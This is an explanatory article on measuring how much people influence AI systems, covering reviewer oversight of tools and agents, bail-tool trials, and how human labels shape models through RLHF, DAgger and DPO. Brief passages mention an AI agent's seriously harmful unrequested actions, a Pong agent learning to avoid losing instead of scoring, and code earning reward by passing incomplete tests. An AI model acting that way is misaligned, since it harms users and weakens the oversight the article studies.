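Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may use the data for performance reviews. If they do, reviewers have a reason to learn to recognize the planted errors, and the catch rate becomes a poor measure of how well they catch real ones.

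### How much the machine's signal leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed measuring the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once we know the machine's signal. This measure doesn't require planted errors or right answers.

Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy. For an action Z that takes each value z with probability p(z), the entropy in bits is

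H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has 0. Write Y for the machine's signal and H(Z|Y) for the average uncertainty about Z that is left when we know Y. Douer and Meyer write this with a slash, as H(Z/Y), but it involves no division. Their measure is

responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

This form suits a system that classifies each case and leaves the action to a person. In the general version, Y stands for everything the machine took in, inferred and selected.

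Take a machine whose signals split evenly between "approve" and "reject", and a reviewer who follows 90 per cent of each. Her actions also split evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit. After either signal she does one thing with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so

H(Z|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

Her score is 0.47. If she followed 99 per cent of the signals, it would be 0.08. A reviewer who ignored the machine and flipped a coin would score 1, the maximum, because knowing the signal would not help us predict his decision. A high score therefore shows that a reviewer decides independently of the machine, which can be worthless.

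The next table compares five reviewers of a machine that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, equally often with each signal.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Machine's errors caught | Douer and Meyer's measure | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 10% | 100% | 0.47 | 100% |
| Follows every signal | 0% | 0% | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides 10% at random | 10% | 10% | 0.47 | 82% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
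| Does the opposite of every signal | 100% | 100% | 0 | 10% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who overrides at random have the same override rate and the same information score, so only seeded errors can distinguish them. The contrarian, who overrides everything, catches every seeded error, but planting some correct outputs would show that he overrides those too. He scores 0 on the information measure because the signal fully predicts his decisions.

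Douer and Meyer also used their measure to predict how much a person would contribute to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets. They assumed an ideal operator, who knows how good the machine is and optimally combines its advice with her own evidence. Her share falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if it is three times as good. When both are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 per cent. When both are equally poor, it is 60 to 80 per cent, because poor advice adds little to her own view.

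An ideal operator should defer to a much better machine, so a low score in this model is not a sign of laziness. It does mean that a rule requiring a human in the loop cannot by itself guarantee human influence. To have much influence and still decide well, the operator needs information or judgement that the machine lacks. The measure also gives a gate and a veto the same score if the person makes the same choices in both, so it does not replace the map.

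Two practical problems limit its use. The formula assumes that behaviour is stable, so a score for a whole session would average the first hour, when the user is alert, with the last, when the user is tired. Calculating a separate score for each period helps. The signal must also vary. If an agent's only signal is an identical request for permission each time, it removes no uncertainty about the user's decision, and a user who rejects 3 prompts in 100 would get the maximum score of 1. An assessor would have to use something else as Y, such as a risk rating of each command.

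The formula also cannot describe a single past decision, because one case has no distribution from which to compute entropy. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two measures for such cases. One compares how far the person's own information and the system's information shaped the assessment of the situation. The other rates how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew. Both depend on a model of what a rational person would have concluded, so errors in that model can distort the results.

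### Randomised comparisons

When users choose how closely to supervise an AI system, a difference in outcomes may come from the users or their work rather than from the supervision. In Anthropic's post, among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

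Choosing at random which cases get the tool solves the problem. The two sets of cases otherwise differ only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck would plausibly produce. Any larger difference is probably due to the tool.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers showed the judge the recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random, and calculated but withheld it in the rest.

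The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when the judge could not see it, and in about 25 per cent when the judge could. Seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The rate of agreement in the second group, about three in four, overstates the tool's influence because the judge would have made the same decision in most of those cases without seeing the recommendation.

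The hidden recommendations also reveal a flaw in Douer and Meyer's measure. The formula gives 0.83 on the published counts for cases where the judge saw the recommendation. It should give 1 for cases where the recommendation stayed hidden, because the tool had no influence on them, but it gives 0.91. Judge and tool both respond to things like a long criminal record, so they often agree even when the judge hasn't seen the recommendation, and the formula counts that agreement as the tool's influence. Blind decisions provide a baseline to correct for this.

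A similar trial in Utah shows that an override rate is a poor measure of influence. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files. These judges were much harsher than the tool. They imposed cash bail where the tool recommended release in 52.7 per cent of all cases when they decided without its advice, and in 46.1 per cent when they had it. Including the few cases where the judge was more lenient than the tool, the advice reduced disagreement from about 58 to 52 per cent. The Utah judges overrode the tool twice as often as the Wisconsin judge, yet it shifted decisions by about the same amount in both places.

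### Whether the decisions got better

A tool can change decisions without improving them. In bail cases, improvement is hard to measure because a judge can make two kinds of mistake and only one is visible. The records show when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge demands bail from someone who would have behaved well without it.

The Wisconsin researchers avoided this problem by comparing the error rates of the two groups. Let q be the share of all arrested people who would behave well if released without bail. The share who received bail unnecessarily is q minus the share whom the judge released and who behaved well. Nobody knows q, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups apart from chance. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's removes q and leaves only quantities in the court records.

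The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated a range for how well the tool would have done alone, and found that it would generally have done worse, mostly by demanding bail from people who did not need it. That result comes from one tool in one court. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study by Rambachan in which a statistical model did better than judges when it replaced them in the cases where they made systematic mistakes.

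Some decisions have no right answer to compare them with. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, therefore uses a measure called algorithmic sensitivity. An assessor can find out whether an algorithm influences admissions decisions even if nobody can say which applicants deserved a place.

An average can also hide differences in how much a tool influences decisions about different groups. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online workers to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and showed some of them a risk score. Scores higher than the workers would otherwise have guessed moved their predictions 25.9 per cent more for black defendants than for white ones, but there was no such difference for lower scores. An assessor should therefore calculate influence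 separately for each group the decisions affect.

### Human and machine together

The natural way to measure what a reviewer contributes is to compare the machine's performance with and without the reviewer. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, so that they could combine studies that used different scales.

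Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The loss came from decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing or making images, showed an apparent gain (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results it could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

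Who was better to begin with mattered even more. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
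| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Compared with the AI alone, adding a person lowered accuracy by four points in the first task and raised it by 17 in the second. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. If so, a person who is much worse at the task than the AI overrides it in the wrong cases.

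Doctors show a milder version of the same problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial in which some physicians could use a large language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

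Later work is more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and studies that suggest larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or when the system is part of a collaborative workflow.

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI, so its findings might no longer hold. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Again, combinations of people and AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35).

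The second figure is based on only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten included a test of the AI alone. Most of this research therefore can't be used to measure what the person added to the AI's performance. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The agreement with the 2024 analysis makes a large error less likely. In both analyses, results varied enormously between studies, so neither average predicts how well a particular hospital or court will do.

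### What repeated use does to reviewers

A reviewer on her first day with a tool may behave very differently after a month. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with this. They define four effects that a trial should estimate. An invented example gives them numbers. Suppose that after a month, doctors who have never had a tool get 70 per cent of diagnoses right, and that the others do as follows:

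| Doctors after a month | Correct | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tool for the first time | 78% | Immediate effect: 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Using it as they have all month | 73% | Global effect: 73 − 70 = +3 |
| Working without it after a month of use | 65% | Skilling effect: 65 − 70 = −5 |

The remaining effect, habituation, compares long-term users with first-time users, which gives 73 − 78 = −5. The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect. A one-day trial would have found a gain of eight points, but the hospital will gain three, and its doctors will do worse than before whenever the tool is down.

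Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four by randomly assigning people to have the tool throughout, never, from a random date, or until a random date. Trials that switch the tool on and off from case to case, as in Wisconsin, can mislead because the judge may carry habits from assisted cases into unassisted ones. An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial found no sign of this, though the test may have been too weak to detect it.

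Reviewers get worse over time for several reasons, which need different remedies. An agent can produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Errors are also rare. If one command in 100 is dangerous and each takes 30 seconds to check, a developer spends 50 minutes checking for every problem she finds, and each safe command she approves in between makes checking seem unnecessary. Automation bias also makes her less likely to look further when a suggestion sounds confident.

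Loss of skill reduces human influence more slowly. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper about industrial automation by Lisanne Bainbridge, which pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, although the operator must still take over when something unusual happens. They think AI agents make this worse because the user has to follow a plan with many steps while approving each one. She soon approves by habit, and gradually loses both her grasp of the current task and the expertise to judge it. Experienced developers, for instance, trust an agent's plan to describe what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

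The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in the Claude Code study fits approval by habit, but it happened within a session, so it is not evidence about expertise. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting loss of skill comes partly from developers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) comes closer to showing such a loss. It describes experiments in which people who received direct answers relied on the system more over time and, when it later went wrong, were worse at noticing even obvious errors. These results could reflect misplaced trust or lost ability. A trial could separate the two by taking the tool away and measuring the skilling effect.

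One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it goes. This explains why reviewing an agent is harder, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn. Their reply to the claim that better explanations will solve the problem is more convincing. A tired reviewer has to read the explanations too, and no screen design can make up for the fatigue of an overlong shift.

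### Remedies and how they have fared

Researchers have tested explanations more than most remedies, with disappointing results. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The 2026 analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, but this is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways. According to a Stanford analysis cited by Spatola, explanations reduce over-reliance only if checking them is easier than doing the task and people have a reason to check. For example, an explanation that takes longer to read than the scan itself does not meet the first condition.

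Changing how the advice is presented has not helped much either. Green and Chen tested six ways of presenting a risk score for bail and loan decisions. People became more accurate in almost every case, but they could not consistently judge the quality of the score or of their own predictions under any of the six. With one exception, they did not rely on the score more when it was performing well.

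Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the two. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new result as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments, because tasks that divide neatly may be easier.

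Mitchell and colleagues list many other measures, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and a break or retraining for anyone who misses a planted error. They present the list as a starting point and call for evaluation. One measure, requiring reviewers to record their own decision before they see the machine's, deserves priority because it also produces data. The machine's answer cannot sway that first decision, so the assessor gets a blind label for every case. The difference between the first and final decisions then measures how far the machine influenced the reviewer. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, and deciding everything twice takes time, so an organisation might require this for one in twenty cases, chosen at random.

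Anthropic responded by taking most of the reviewing away from people. In auto mode, the classifier checks each action, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A team that follows this advice should test its reviewers by planting errors among those changes too, because developers who rarely approve anything may be more alert when a prompt appears, or may have forgotten what a dangerous one looks like.

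## How human judgements change a model through training

Other people largely determine how much a labeller influences a trained model. They pick the examples she sees, write her instructions, combine her answers with those of other labellers, and decide how much training may change the model. Who makes these decisions depends on the training procedure.

### Active learning: the program picks the cases

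In active learning, the program sends people the cases the model is least certain about. If a moderation model gives each post a probability of breaking the rules, the program might pick the posts closest to 0.5, because a label on a post scored 0.99 would probably just confirm the score.

The engineers choose the first examples, the measure of uncertainty and how many labels to pay for, while the labeller decides only the label. Natarajan and colleagues object that this arrangement treats people as efficient labelling machines. They contrast it with machine teaching, in which an expert breaks the problem into parts and guides what the model learns.

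The moderation platform described earlier uses a form of active learning, since its next model is trained on reviewers' verdicts on posts with middling scores. But if users invent a new slang term for a threat and the model scores those posts at 0.02, the platform publishes them, no reviewer sees them, and next month's training data contains no correction. Reviewers can catch such confident mistakes only if the engineers also send them a random sample of posts.

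Asking people about uncertain cases doesn't always help. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software to play video games and move simulated robots by asking people to compare short clips of its behaviour. They trained several models to predict people's choices and asked about the clips those models disagreed on most. In some tasks, this worked worse than picking clips at random.

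### DAgger: an expert corrects the learner's own mistakes

Labelling is harder to organise when a model acts step by step, because each action affects which situation comes next. Suppose developers record an expert driver and train software to copy her. She stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to steer back from the edge. Once the software drifts, it has no example to follow and will probably make another mistake.

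*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly such errors can build up. If the software errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the limit over 100 steps is 10 mistakes. If errors did not lead to further errors, the expected number would be 0.1.

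Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has four steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and developers train a first version of the software on her actions.
2. That version performs the task, and the expert records what she would have done in each situation it reaches.
3. Developers add her answers to all the earlier data and train a new version.
4. They repeat the second and third steps, then keep the version that performs best in tests.

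The expert decides the right action in situations that the software's own behaviour leads to. In the simplest form of DAgger, her answers don't affect the run in progress, so she may steer left while the car continues to the right and leaves the road. In a variant, she controls the car part of the time, and each movement of the wheel then both steers the car and becomes a training example.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples of a human expert's steering. When they trained only on laps the expert had driven, more laps brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never after fifteen. The extra labels helped only when they covered the learner's mistakes, so the method needs repetition.

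An "expert" in such a system can be a program instead of a person. In a second experiment, with a Super Mario game, Ross and colleagues used a planning program that had access to the game's internal state. Software trained only on the planner's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them.

DAgger's theoretical advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable. Its guarantee includes a factor for how much worse the rest of the task goes after one wrong action, even if the expert takes over immediately. When this factor is small, total mistakes grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, T. If one error can ruin the rest of the task, the guarantee may be no better than that for simple copying. For example, once an AI agent has deleted the only copy of a database, the expert has nothing useful to demonstrate.

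### Learning from preferences

Active learning and DAgger both need someone who can supply the right answer. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a good one themselves. Christiano and colleagues also found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is built on such comparisons:

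1. Developers choose a starting model and a set of prompts. They have often already trained the starting model on answers that people wrote.
2. The model generates two or more answers to each prompt.
3. A labeller, following the developers' instructions, records which answer is better. This record is a preference label.
4. A computer fits a reward model, which scores answers, to the labels.
5. The computer adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. The reward model judges these answers, and no person needs to read them.
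6. Labellers compare answers from the new model, and the process starts again.

Training can go badly wrong if people give feedback only at the start. When Christiano and colleagues trained software this way to play Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley kept repeating. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of what people wanted. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback during training.

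In the fourth step, the reward model gives answer A a score rA and answer B a score rB. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that

P(A preferred to B) = s(rA − rB), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, s, turns any gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, and larger gaps give probabilities closer to 100 per cent. A score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt, because adding 5 to all of them would leave the predictions unchanged.

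Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother who has not repaid an earlier loan. Answer A advises against it, and answer B suggests lending a small sum. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the best fit makes s(rA − rB) equal to 0.7, so rA − rB is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. At this point the reward model's scores still reflect the disagreement among raters.

### How one setting can erase a minority

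In the fifth step, training balances reward against a penalty for leaving the starting model:

maximise: average reward − b × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and the developers choose b, the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution:

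new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r/b)

Here r is the answer's reward score, and ∝ means "proportional to". The objective equals a constant minus b times the model's divergence from this distribution, so it is highest when the model matches the distribution exactly.

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer about the loan, the odds of A after training are (70/30)^(1/b). The table shows the results for four values of b, using the same raters and labels each time.

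| b | Odds of A against B | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

With b at 0.1, about 2 of every 10,000 users who asked would get answer B, although 30 per cent of raters preferred it. Developers typically set b between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). Values in this range raise the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100.

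*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows that with no penalty, the best solution always gives the highest-scoring answer. A split of 51 to 49 would then become 100 to 0.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that developers use the penalty partly to keep answers varied, while Slocum and colleagues blame it for making them uniform. Both are correct, because the penalty preserves more variety than training without one, but a small b still leaves much less variety than the raters showed.

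The starting model also affects the result. Suppose it is 99 times as likely to give B as A, perhaps because most advice in its training text encourages generosity within families. With b at 0.5, only about 5 per cent of answers would be A, even though 70 raters preferred it. With b at 0.1, 98 per cent would be A. The people who wrote the training text can therefore outweigh the labellers if b is high enough.

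*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the method reproduces the raters' split only if b is 1 and the starting model favours neither answer. In the paper's experiments, the starting models usually favoured one of the two answers strongly, possibly because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities.

Training usually stops before it reaches the mathematical optimum, so a deployed model may be less uniform than the formula predicts. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the distortion, but point out that training still moves the model towards a distorted target.

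Uniformity is sometimes desirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which a model should know about but not repeat in half its answers. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in one dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Favouring the majority can then filter out mistakes. This justifies it for questions of fact and careless labelling, but not for the loan to the brother, on which sensible people differ.

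Developers could treat the two kinds of question differently. Slocum and colleagues divided the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that keeps its answers varied. In theory, a suitable setting reproduces the split among raters, weighted by the starting model's leanings. But the best results came from settings between that one and the standard method, because too much variety lowered answer quality.

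Xiao and colleagues' alternative reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29 per cent on one small language model and 41 per cent on another, with some loss of fluency. They compared the trained models with a reward model, so the improvement is only weak evidence of how well the trained models matched people.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that developers can train directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has the same theoretical solution, so the choice of b matters just as much. DPO also makes it easy to reuse a public set of labels, but those labellers judged some other model's answers and may never see the new model's. Until somebody collects labels on the new model's answers, human judgement has entered training only once and there is no cycle.

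### How few people shaped the early systems

Christiano and colleagues needed little human work. People compared pairs of clips, making 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer, so a task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1 per cent of the software's interactions with its environment, while the reward model scored all of them. For an Atari game, the labelling would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

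With so few labels, one person's habits could be visible in the results. One simulated robot improved unevenly because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. The researchers themselves supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks. They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons.

The researchers also influenced the model by deciding how to treat the labels. If a contractor said that two clips could not be compared, they left the pair out of the training data. They also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person would answer at random, which limited how much any one label could affect the reward model.

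Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to a large language model, GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers used to train a version called InstructGPT. The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each, giving 6 to 36 pairs to compare per prompt. If each prompt went to one contractor and they shared the work equally, each handled roughly 800 prompts.

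Training on the judgements of 40 people had a large effect. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. People who had supplied no training data liked the InstructGPT models about as much as the original labellers did. This suggests that the models had learned more than the original labellers' quirks, though the new labellers came from the same suppliers.

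The labellers were only one of several groups who influenced the model:

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Mostly customers using OpenAI's test interface; labellers wrote some of the early ones |
| Example answers for the starting model | Labellers |
| Which answer is better | Labellers, under the researchers' instructions |
| Who could work as a labeller | Researchers, partly by testing agreement with their own judgements |
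| Strength of the penalty (b = 0.02) | Researchers |

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model with their own preferences as well as the labellers', because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. Customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or South-East Asia, and more than 96 per cent of the data was in English.

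The researchers' choices could matter more than any single labeller's because their instructions applied to everyone's rankings. For example, during training they told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that these were what they really cared about.

The process was also less cyclical than it looks in diagrams. Most of the compared answers came from models trained only on written examples, and only some came from models already trained using the reward model. An assessor should therefore ask how many rounds of labelling followed the first, as well as whether the developer used RLHF.

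### What disagreement between raters means

Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. These rates are high for such a varied task, but they don't show why people disagreed.

An agreement rate of 73 per cent could mean that every comparison splits the labellers about 84 to 16, or that they all agree on 46 per cent of comparisons and split evenly on the rest. In the first case, each comparison has a clear majority for training to follow. In the second, more than half have no majority, so the result can depend on which labellers happen to be assigned.

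The formula shows how large those accidents can be. If 100 raters split evenly and the starting model favours neither answer, the trained model gives each answer half the time. If one rater changes her mind, making the split 51 to 49, A's share rises to 88 per cent when b = 0.02. At 70 to 30, the same change would have almost no effect, because nearly every answer would already be A. A rater's influence therefore depends on how divided the others are. To measure a real rater's influence, researchers would have to estimate what the model would have learned without her labels.

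The developer may not be able to tell from the labels which situation they are in. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, because of the cost. The reward model can learn some of the disagreement from labels on similar prompts, but one label can't show that 30 people in 100 would have chosen the other answer to a particular question. If several people labelled even a sample of the comparisons, the developer could see where they disagree.

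*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind standard RLHF: each person has a preference about an answer, the labelling task captures it, and combining the labels recovers a true signal. Much of the research on disagreement challenges the third. The first two may fail before any labels are combined. For instance, a labeller with no preference between two nearly identical emails still has to choose one, and her label looks the same as one based on a firm preference.

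Most methods still treat disagreement as noise around one shared goal, according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026). *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues in which the demographic mix of raters, the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement could each affect what a model learned. Two developers with equally careful labellers could therefore end up with different models.

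### When a model supplies the judgement

Developers can also have a model compare the answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe methods in which a language model produces preference labels for qualities such as safety, while people supply only a written rubric. Given the rubric and two answers, the grading model picks one, and developers use its choice in training just as they would a labeller's. Earlier labellers still have some indirect influence, because developers trained those grading models on human feedback.

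The formulas are the same whether a label comes from a person or a model, but replacing people can still change the result. Suppose the developers of the loan chatbot replace their 100 raters with a grading model, which picks A in 98 of 100 trials. The fitted gap rises from 0.85 to about 3.9. With b at 0.5 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the share of A rises from 84 per cent to 99.96 per cent. The grading model is more consistent than the raters, so most of the disagreement is gone before b has any effect.

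A rubric can also assign points. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gets five points for the correct dose, three for telling the user when to see a doctor, and one for being brief. A short answer with the correct dose scores six, and a longer one that also says when to see a doctor scores eight. If the rubric's author lowers the value of that advice to half a point, the long answer scores 5.5 and the short one is preferred. Her edit reverses the verdict on every similar pair graded from then on, perhaps many thousands, while a labeller who changed her mind about a pair would change only one verdict.

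For some tasks, an automatic check can replace the comparison. A program can run the code that a model has written and give a reward if the code passes a set of tests. Here people exercise their judgement by choosing the problems and writing the tests. No labeller reviews the code, so if nobody writes a test for an empty file, code that crashes on empty files can still earn the full reward.

Written guidance already had a strong effect on models when people did the grading. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright, and on that task human feedback worked significantly better than labels computed from the official reward. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. When a model takes over the grading, the people who write the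 guidance keep their influence, but no labellers remain who might question an instruction or quietly ignore it.

The amount of labelling that people still do can vary widely, as it did between types of content at TikTok. A developer can truthfully say that it trained a chatbot on human feedback even if a model produced most of the labels. The assessor should therefore ask how many of the judgements behind the current version came from people, how many from grading models and how many from automatic checks.

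She should also ask who wrote each rubric, principle and test, and who approved it. An author who can inspect the resulting grades and revise the text imposes an advance constraint on the grading. If nobody shows the author the grades, the rubric counts only as part of the design. A manager who must approve a rubric before anyone can use it is a gate for that rubric, even if she never reads an answer that it grades.

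The grading model needs testing too. The developer can compare its choices with people's blind labels on a random sample of pairs. The developer shouldn't expect perfect agreement, since Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. The developer should also break the results down by topic. If 20 of 1,000 sampled pairs concern loans between relatives and the grading model contradicts people on 15 of them, the overall agreement rate falls by only 1.5 percentage points.

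## How to measure human influence on a trained model

To measure people's influence on a trained model, an assessor has to compare the model with the one that would exist if those people had judged differently or had not judged at all. These two comparisons can give very different answers.

Of the loan chatbot's 100 raters, 70 preferred answer A, which advises against lending. With the penalty b at 0.5, about 84 per cent of users who ask get A. If ten of the raters who chose A came from one agency and the developer dropped their labels, the split would be 60 to 30, the odds of A would be (60/30)², or 4 to 1, and A's share would fall to 80 per cent. If the developer kept their labels but the ten had chosen B, the split would be 60 to 40 and A's share only 69 per cent.

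A fall from 84 to 80 per cent applies every time someone asks the question, so out of 10,000 users who ask, about 450 would get B instead of A. By contrast, a reviewer who vetoes one of the chatbot's answers changes the advice that only one user receives.

The effect can also look larger or smaller depending on how the assessor expresses it. With b at 0.1, dropping the same ten raters lowers A's share from 99.98 to 99.90 per cent, a difference of only 0.08 percentage points. The same change makes B, the minority's answer, five times as common, because the number of users who get it rises from 2 to 10 in 10,000.

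### Retraining without a group's labels

The most direct method is to remove the labels, train again with everything else unchanged, and compare the two models. This costs at least one extra training run, and one is rarely enough. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical labels can produce different models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore separates the output of a single run on a set of examples S into two parts:

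output = F(S) + noise

F(S) is the average output over many runs on the same set. Researchers commonly estimate it from five or more.

Suppose A's share varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the developer trains once with the ten raters and once without them, the difference has a standard error of 4.2 points, about the size of the effect. Five runs of each would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points, just small enough to detect the effect.

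Testing labels one at a time takes far more computation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a test on GPT2-small, a tiny language model by current standards. The researchers chose 50 training examples at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 more with a different one of those examples left out each time, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within each seed, every run used the same initial parameters and data order to reduce differences due to chance.

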